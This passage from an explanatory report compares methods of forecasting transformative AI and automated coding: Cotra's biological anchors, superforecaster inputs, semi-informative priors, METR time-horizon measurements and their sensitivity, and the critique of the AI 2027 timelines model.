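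Published models rarely assume steady growth. METR expects the growth of physical compute to slow from 2.6-fold to twofold a year around 2030, and then gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. When the rate changes, the forecaster adds up each year's growth until the total closes the gap.

### Six estimates of the requirement

The best-known forecast of this kind, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). Cotra used the term for a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, once many copies of it were running. This milestone differs from the Automated Coder. The forecast gives the date when the compute becomes affordable, and the model itself might come later.

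Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one in six ways, based on the human brain and its evolution, and gave each estimate a weight. All six assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^31 | 20% |
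| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from months or years at a time | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. In that case, the model assumes no TAI this century.

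For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied her estimate of the brain's computation, about 10^15 FLOP per second, by 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, to get 10^24 FLOP. That was only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft. She then multiplied the lifetime figure by 1,000, partly because AI systems need far more practice than people do. AlphaStar, for example, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that our average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

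For the three horizon anchors, the requirement is:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience, with a median of 10^16 FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. N is the number of stretches of length H that training needs, and it grows with the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The medium horizon has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, so each stretch takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training needs roughly 10^14 stretches, for a total of about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

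Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A transformative model would probably need skills with many different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on how the training data are split among those skills. In one simple scheme, a fraction q of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. That difference is about five orders of magnitude, which would take almost 5 years to cover at 12-fold annual growth and 13 years at 2.5-fold.

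The genome anchor combines a brain's computing power with only 750 million parameters. Cotra doubted it because the same reasoning implied that in 2020 a developer could have spent about $2 million to train a mouse-scale model that learns new video games quickly, but nobody had such a model.

She also used the lack of transformative AI in 2020 as evidence. If transformative AI needed little more compute than AlphaStar, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This raised the median for the lifetime anchor from 10^27 to 10^28 but hardly affected the larger anchors.

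Cotra wrote that the weights depend on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person". Epoch AI's summary of her report lists slightly different weights, with 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

### When the compute becomes affordable

The supply side of the model depends on spending, hardware prices and algorithms. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected a company to spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025 and about $100 billion by 2040, with spending doubling roughly every two years. After that, she capped spending at 1% of the largest country's economic output, based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of one million.

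Better algorithms reduce the compute required. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, every three years for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total reduction for each anchor, from 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor. The three inputs multiplied together make effective compute grow only 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year in the late 2020s.

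With these inputs, the probability that the compute is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the probabilities were probably too high in the short run, because the model leaves out obstacles such as regulation, and too low in the long run, because researchers might find routes to TAI other than scaling up 2020 methods.

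In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median to 2040. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a higher chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress.

She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar buys. Hadshar lists three corrections: newer chips were two to three times better value than the one she had used, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and developers were using about half of their chips' capacity instead of a third. Together these raise her estimate of computation per dollar by a factor of 6 to 13. At 2.5-fold growth a year, this brings the date forward by two to three years, so most of the ten-year revision must have had other causes.

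### Each anchor under different growth inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and their forecasts implied that spending would then double only every 8.4 years. They also expected the price of computation to fall more slowly than Cotra did, halving every 4.1 years, but algorithms to improve faster, with the compute needed halving every 1.6 years.

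Hadshar put these inputs into the model and left the anchors and weights unchanged. The median date for TAI moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the probability of TAI by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Spending growth was the largest single cause of the change. The superforecasters themselves expected TAI even later. When the survey defined TAI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, they gave it less than a 4% chance by 2070, compared with 35% from the model with their inputs, so they probably did not accept the rest of the model.

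The following table illustrates the date each anchor would give on its own if its median were the exact requirement. The first column of dates uses Cotra's inputs, with 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020 and a US economy that starts at $21 trillion and grows 3% a year. The second uses the superforecasters' inputs with Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress. In the third, effective compute starts at 10^23 FLOP in 2020 and grows 10.7-fold a year with no ceiling. That rate comes from Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 blog post that draws on Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and on AI companies' plans.

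| Anchor used alone | Cotra's growth inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2057 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2042 | 2071 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2080 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | after 2100 | 2035 |
| Evolution | after 2100 | after 2100 | 2037 |

The growth inputs move the date at least as much as the choice among the horizon anchors. With the medium horizon, changing the growth inputs moves the date from 2031 to 2080, a range of 49 years. With Cotra's growth inputs, switching from the short horizon to the long one moves it by 28 years. The two choices also interact. The formula divides the compute gap by the growth rate, so the choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster. At 10.7-fold annual growth, it takes less than 13 years to cover the 13 orders of magnitude between the lifetime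 and evolution anchors.

Some of the difference between the columns comes from the ceilings, which are a structural choice. Astral Codex Ten puts Cotra's expected growth at 3.6-fold a year, presumably including the rapid rise in spending she forecast for the years before 2025. At a steady 3.6-fold with no ceilings, even the evolution anchor gives 2052. The ceilings on spending, hardware and algorithms push it past 2100 in the first column. But 10.7-fold growth is unlikely to last until 2037, because physical compute would have to become billions of times larger than in 2020. If growth slows around 2030, as METR expects, the later dates in the third column are too early.

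Cotra's published probabilities include much less of this variation than the table does, because she gave the requirement a wide distribution but used a single number for each growth input. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed this out and concluded that the model was overconfident. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

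### Whether comparisons with the brain help

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thought the whole method was flawed. According to Astral Codex Ten, he did not trust the anchors and expected a paradigm change that no estimate of gradual algorithmic progress could capture. Similarly, an engineer could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and a steady trend in efficiency would not have captured that change.

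The case for focusing on compute is that a lack of it had often held AI back. Epoch AI notes that researchers proposed many successful deep learning methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. The new paradigm also had not arrived by February 2026, when Astral Codex Ten judged that progress had mostly followed the scaling trends.

Yudkowsky's second argument has held up better. He expected that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a faster approach before then. Forecasts well before 2050 now look much more reasonable than they did in 2020, although so far this is because existing methods improved quickly. His argument applies to any compute-based forecast with a distant date, because such a forecast depends on there being only one route to the milestone.

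Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the anchors but defends them as bounds in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The evolution anchor is the natural upper bound. Cotra thought there was a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, partly because AI had already learned tasks such as recognising objects with vastly less compute than evolution used. But an upper bound on compute usefully limits the date only if growth is fast. In the illustrative table, the evolution anchor gives 2037 at 10.7-fold growth but allows any date this century with Cotra's growth inputs.

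Evidence since 2020 has not settled which horizon is right. Astral Codex Ten considers the short horizon ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not AGI. But the effective horizon describes the feedback a model gets in training, which can cover much shorter spans than the tasks it can later do. If systems trained mostly on short-horizon feedback can do hours of work, short-horizon training may be more powerful than Cotra assumed in 2020, and she moved towards that view in 2022. The dispute makes little difference to the median, because the medium horizon is near the middle of the six anchors. Astral Codex Ten reports that using it alone barely changes the model's estimates.

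If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2020, it reaches about 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2026, 100 times the median for the lifetime anchor. Cotra ruled out requirements that developers could already afford, and anyone who thinks that no existing system is transformative by her definition should now repeat that step. Doing so removes most of the lifetime anchor's distribution and part of the short-horizon anchor's. Updating the growth rate without repeating the step makes the forecast too early.

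### Which growth inputs were too slow

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model rested mainly on the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, would continue. On this view, if computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually have enough to meet almost any requirement, so estimating the requirement from biology adds little. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it is still useful to work out what date this assumption implies. But it accepts the more general point that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers that its author barely investigated.

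The estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to matter most, though nostalgebraist had mentioned it only in passing. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but according to the figures in Astral Codex Ten's comparison, the actual gain was about 200%, or threefold. Her forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close. She left out the growing length of training runs, which also raises the compute a developer can use.

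Total growth was 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of that difference. The medium-horizon requirement is about 11.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^23 FLOP of 2020. Steady growth of 3.6-fold a year, with no ceilings, would reach it in 2041. Correcting only the growth from algorithms moves that date to 2032, and correcting everything moves it to 2031. John Crox, who assembled the comparison, made the same corrections in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which borrows Cotra's anchors, and its date moved from 2043 to 2030.

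The superforecasters also underestimated spending, and their error showed much sooner. Hadshar reports that by 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run was already above their forecast for 2024. Computation per dollar was also already above their forecast and outside their 90% interval. They made these forecasts two years after Cotra's report and for an earlier date than hers. Their inputs are therefore hard to defend in a multiverse analysis today, although a slowdown in spending after 2030 is still plausible.

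Partly because of such corrections, compute-based models now give central dates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study of image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained leading classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, and the trend implied that the compute required halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI because researchers could optimise directly for the image test but could not do so for a transformative model. Such a model might also need advances in several areas at once, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her forecasting model.

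Later research, summarised by Astral Codex Ten, found that the measured rate of progress can differ tenfold between tasks. On easy tasks, researchers have already made most of the simple improvements. Matching AlexNet was easy by the standards of 2020, while frontier AI abilities still had a lot of room for improvement, so Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction.

The table converts several estimates into yearly gains. As an illustration, the last column shows how long it would take to close a gap of 10 orders of magnitude if growth in physical compute stayed at METR's 2.6-fold.

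| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Compute needed halves every | Yearly gain | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 3.5 years | 1.2-fold | 20.0 |
| Cotra, medium horizon and above | 2 years | 1.4-fold | 17.7 |
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold | 15.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 9 months | 2.5-fold | 12.2 |
| Epoch AI, cited by Astral Codex Ten | 7.6 months | 3-fold | 11.2 |
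| METR, January 2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold | 9.0 |

The two most recent estimates still differ by more than two years. METR also assumes for simplicity that algorithms for training AI and for running it improve at the same rate. If they don't, a single number for software efficiency cannot describe both.

The recent sources agree more closely on total growth than on its parts. Astral Codex Ten combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with threefold algorithmic progress, while METR combines 2.6-fold with fivefold. Their totals are 10.7-fold and 13-fold, which close the gap in 9.7 and 9.0 years, respectively. Treating the two inputs as independent and including the other pairings widens the range to 7.8-fold to 18-fold for growth and 8.0 to 11.2 years for the wait.

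Those extra pairings are probably not defensible. One way to estimate algorithmic progress is to measure how much AI's abilities have improved and subtract the part that extra hardware explains, so a lower estimate of hardware growth means a higher estimate of algorithmic progress. An analyst who varies the two separately creates combinations that contradict the observed improvement, just as varying coding uplift and the elasticity of substitution separately did in Kwa's example. It is safer to vary total growth and to split it only when hardware and algorithms are expected to grow differently, for example because a chip shortage would slow one more than the other.

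### Forecasting without a compute requirement

Tom Davidson also proposed a method called semi-informative priors, which avoids the question of how much compute a milestone needs. It treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. Every failure makes success on the next trial a little less likely. If the first trial had a probability p of success and n trials have failed, the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is:

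P = m / (1/p + n + m − 1)

The forecaster has to choose p and decide what counts as a trial. For example, if each year since 1956, when AI research became its own field, counts as one trial, there have been 70 failures by 2026. The probability of AGI within the next ten years is then 2.6% if p is 1/300 and 5.6% if p is 1/100.

A trial could instead be a doubling of effective compute. Suppose there have been 100 doublings since 1956. At 10.7-fold yearly growth, the next ten years contain 34 more, and the two values of p give 7.9% and 14.6%. At 3.6-fold growth there are 18 more, giving 4.3% and 8.3%. This version still depends on the growth inputs, even though it has no requirement. The comparison also uses the same p for a year and for a doubling, though there is no strong reason to give the two equal chances of success.

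These probabilities are low because the method deliberately ignores almost everything known about AI except how long people have tried and how much they have invested. The formula gives the same answer whether today's systems can barely write a sentence or already write most of a company's code, so a forecaster has to account for evidence about their abilities separately.

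## Extrapolating measured capability instead of compute

A forecaster can measure the ability of existing AI systems, find the trend and extend it to a milestone. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses an AI system's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, measured by how long they take a human professional. This method doesn't require an estimate of how much a brain computes, but the forecaster still has to decide how long a horizon the milestone requires and whether the trend will last until then.

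### From task results to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the longest, making a financial program run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

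For each AI system, they fitted a logistic curve:

p = σ( β · [ln h − ln t] )

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's automation model. The fitting procedure chooses h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

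horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon for 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and the system should succeed on 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

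### From a horizon to a date

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If D is the doubling time, H0 the horizon today and H* the horizon that the milestone requires, the wait is:

months = D × log2(H* / H0)

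They set H* at 167 hours, a month of full-time work, partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. The fitted line reaches that horizon in mid-2029. OpenAI's o3, the best system of April 2025, was above the line with a horizon of 110 minutes, so extrapolating from o3 instead gives the end of 2028.

To test this date, they took one source of error at a time, changed the data at random 10,000 times and recorded the date that each version gave. They resampled the tasks, attempts and AI systems. They also varied the task weights and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that flattens the fitted curve), and multiplied task lengths by random factors as large as the differences between human attempts. The 80% interval was about two years wide, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. When they used only the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, half the probability fell in late 2026 and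 2027, but that trend was based on just seven systems.

This analysis assumes that the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues wrote that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which the analysis included. The two-year interval therefore measures how well they knew the past trend and greatly understates their uncertainty about the future.

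One omitted choice is whose completion times to use when measuring the time horizon. When METR tested some programming tasks from its own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI systems' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. Measured in maintainers' time, the horizon would be 5 to 18 times shorter. At a seven-month doubling time, AI systems would then reach any given horizon 16 to 29 months later, compared with a published interval about 24 months wide.

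### Sixteen versions of one measurement

A March 2026 METR research note is the closest thing to a published multiverse analysis of time horizons. It tried other ways of analysing the same results. METR had about 230 tasks by then, none longer than 30 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, at 12 hours. Few tasks were hard enough to test its limits, so its horizon depended more on the choice of analysis than any other system's did.

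The logistic curve implies that a capable system almost never fails at very easy tasks, but real systems sometimes do. Fitting those few failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR then tried about a dozen other curves. Some allowed a small chance of failure on any task, some had thicker tails, and some assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape. The alternatives lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR hid one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the hidden family. A logistic curve with the same steepness, β, for every AI system predicted best. Estimating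 β separately for each system apparently added more noise than information.

The choice of tasks mattered more. The instructions and solutions for about 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer might have trained on them by accident. Leaving these tasks out changed most systems' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

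The task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated on average, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the lengths, recording how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

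METR also combined some of these choices. The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours for four curves, with and without the public tasks and the noise correction. Most of the uncorrected figures are approximate because they were calculated from METR's corrected figures and the percentage changes it reports.

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks | All tasks, noise corrected | Private tasks, noise corrected |
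|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 12.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, same steepness for all systems | 8.4 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

METR's headline figure, 12 hours, is the highest of the 16. As an illustration, by the indices used for the uplift grid, the set of tasks accounts for 52% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, the noise correction for 34% and the curve for only 3%, with the rest due to interactions. The curve matters little here partly because the noise correction brings the estimates from different curves closer together. The curve with the same steepness for all systems gives by far the lowest horizon on all tasks before the correction, and the highest after it.

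### What a longer horizon means

All of METR's logistic curves assume that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with the formula:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log2 t)

Each AI system has its own ability α, while β and f are the same for all systems. f converts human time into difficulty for AI and can be any smooth function that never decreases.

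A second model also gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around f, and allows repeated attempts at the same task to have correlated outcomes. The correlation is strong. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight different tasks.

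Nguyen and Fithian tested both models on tasks they had left out of the fitting, using four measures of accuracy and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both models did better than METR's best curve in all 12 combinations. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so it is weaker evidence about the newest systems.

They found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that METR's half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than its two-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

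This matters for forecasts because the growth of the horizon depends on the shape of f as well as on progress in AI. The same gain in ability lengthens the horizon more where f is flat than where it is steep. Extrapolating to 167 hours therefore depends on the shape of f beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect f to stay nearly straight for longer tasks, and think it could turn unusually flat or steep again.

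They also compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of α, rescaled to fit the same chart. The two were almost identical, and METR's horizons were closer to these estimates than to Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks better than it tracks the length of tasks that AI can do.

### The slope outweighs the measurement

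Going from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings, which is 27 months at a seven-month doubling time or 15 months at a four-month one. Counted from February 2026, when METR published Opus 4.6's horizon, those periods end in May 2028 and May 2027. The table shows the results for lower starting points.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at 7 per doubling | Months at 4 per doubling |
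|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (METR's headline figure) | 3.8 | 27 | 15 |
| 8.4 hours (best curve in METR's test) | 4.3 | 30 | 17 |
| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 4.5 | 32 | 18 |
| 5.2 hours (lowest of the 16) | 5.0 | 35 | 20 |

Leaving out the public tasks delays the predicted date by only three to five months, and even using the lowest of the 16 horizons delays it by five to eight. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes the date 11 to 15 months earlier. The doubling time has a larger effect because an error in it accumulates with every remaining doubling, while a 40% error in the horizon shifts the date by less than one doubling time.

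For a related reason, Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI, so an easy set of tasks raises every system's horizon and a hard set lowers them all. Such errors shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

But the choice of tasks can also change the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. Most of the new figures were within the old confidence intervals, but the trend became faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, puts growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

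A choice that affects only the newest systems also changes the slope. Suppose a forecaster estimates a four-month doubling time from two systems released two years apart, and leaving out the public tasks lowers only the later system's horizon, by 40%. The doubling time becomes 4.6 months, and the wait for a 167-hour horizon grows from 15 months to 21. It would grow to only 18 if the doubling time stayed at four months. A real fit uses many systems, so the effect would usually be smaller.

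### Which trend, and how far to follow it

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model used horizons to set the effective compute required for the Automated Coder (AC), which is a different milestone from a one-month horizon. This meant choosing both the horizon at which AI could replace a company's coders and the shape of the horizon trend. In the model's formula, each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the doubling before. Growth is exponential if d is 1 and superexponential if d is below 1. According to METR, changing d can move AC from 2028 to 2049.

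Kokotajlo preferred superexponential growth, which gave him AC in late 2029. The AI Futures Project reports that switching to exponential growth, with his other values unchanged, delayed AC by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030, so the shorter doubling time offset most of the delay. Kokotajlo doubted that his other values should stay fixed, because someone who expects exponential growth may also expect AC to require a different time horizon.

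The argument for superexponential growth assumes that AI systems will outperform people on tasks of every length. Such a system would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches, so growth must speed up at some point. One objection is that METR measures success in absolute terms, not relative to people's, so even an excellent system has a finite horizon if it succeeds less often as tasks get longer. The argument also gives little indication of when growth should start to speed up. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which does reach infinity.

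Growth has been faster since 2024, which could be the start of superexponential growth, a new steady rate or a temporary burst. Kokotajlo leaned towards a burst, because other benchmarks sped up at the same time and nobody expects those to go to infinity. Companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems practise tasks and learn from the results. They cannot keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up most of their training compute. *METR Time Horizons* also forecasts slower growth from 2026 or 2027.

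The horizon required for AC is just as uncertain. In December 2025, Kokotajlo asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The illustrative table below starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026 and uses 167 working hours per month. In the two right-hand columns, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table does not include any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

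| Required 80% horizon | Steady 7-month doublings | Steady 4-month doublings | Shrinking, first takes 7 months | Shrinking, first takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50 months | 29 | 37 | 21 |
| 1 year | 75 | 43 | 47 | 27 |
| 3 years | 86 | 49 | 51 | 29 |
| 100 years | 122 | 70 | 59 | 34 |
| Infinite | never | never | 70 | 40 |

If the doubling time stays constant, raising the requirement from one month to 100 years adds between three and a half and six years. If the doubling time shrinks, the same increase adds only one to two years, because the last doublings take so little time. So even when two forecasters disagree about the requirement, their dates may depend mostly on whether they expect the doubling time to stay constant.

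If the horizon doubled every four months for one more year and every seven months after that, reaching a one-year horizon would take 66 months, which is between the fast and slow cases but much closer to the slow one. This temporary burst would matter far more for a nearer target, such as a 50% horizon of 167 hours, which would take 18 months to reach, compared with 15 if the fast growth never ended.

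### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. An accompanying timelines model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that codes as well as the best engineer at a leading company but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated the 80% horizon, starting from 15 minutes. It put about 40 to 45% of the weight on a superexponential curve, in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

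In June 2025, a pseudonymous computational physicist published a long critique aimed mainly at this curve. The curve's shrinking doublings add up to 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, as Lifland estimated. Before counting any help from AI in research, the curve reaches that horizon in 37 months from a start of 15 minutes and in 45 months from a start of 15 nanoseconds. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the superhuman coder by eight months. The date depends mostly on the curve's form and its two growth parameters, and the modellers had given no range for the 10% shrinkage.

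He also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's measurements. Both were superexponential and matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Under six sets of assumptions about which measurements to trust and how growth would continue, his dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. The six sets form a small multiverse of structural choices, though he endorsed none of them and did not consider them equally likely.

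Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that nobody should lower the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. They think greater capability makes doublings easier, so a system with a 15-nanosecond horizon should also have much slower doublings. This would shift the whole curve, and the forecast date, later. Their reply answers the nanosecond example, but it also means that an analyst cannot vary the starting horizon and the doubling time separately. It does not provide evidence for the 10%, which they agreed was highly uncertain.

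They accepted several other points. A bug in the code had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and fixing it alone made the median nine months later. A widely shared graph of the superexponential trend had not come from the model. Fixing the problems that he and another critic found, along with a few they found themselves, moved the median with Lifland's values from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. But they did not accept the criticism of the curve, and concluded that superexponential growth had deserved more weight than they gave it.

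Later revisions to the forecast came more from changing the assumed feedback from automated research than from changing the shape of the trend. With median values, the *AI 2027* model gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth, a difference of 20 months. Its successor, the AI Futures Model, gave December 2031 even with superexponential growth, mostly because it assumes less of this feedback.

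### Where measured horizons stand

METR has nearly run out of tasks hard enough to measure the best AI systems. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, that was still the last logged update as of 6 October 2026. The latest published time horizons are therefore for AI systems from the spring.

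The uncertainty is large even for horizons below 16 hours. Metavert lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, a range of almost two doublings.

The missing measurements could have shown whether doubling times were steady or shrinking. Suppose that the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and that the next doubling took four months. A year later, the horizon would be 96 hours with steady doublings and about 125 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. That difference is small compared with the usual measurement error, and both figures are far beyond what METR can measure. After two years, the gap would be more than sixfold, but measuring it would require tasks that take people several months. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up on measuring horizons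 by 2027, because the cost of building and timing tasks grows with their length. Forecasters could not then distinguish a steady trend from one that would reach infinity at a finite date.

### Three ways to anchor the Automated Coder

Before the measurements stopped, new results had brought the forecasts forward. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

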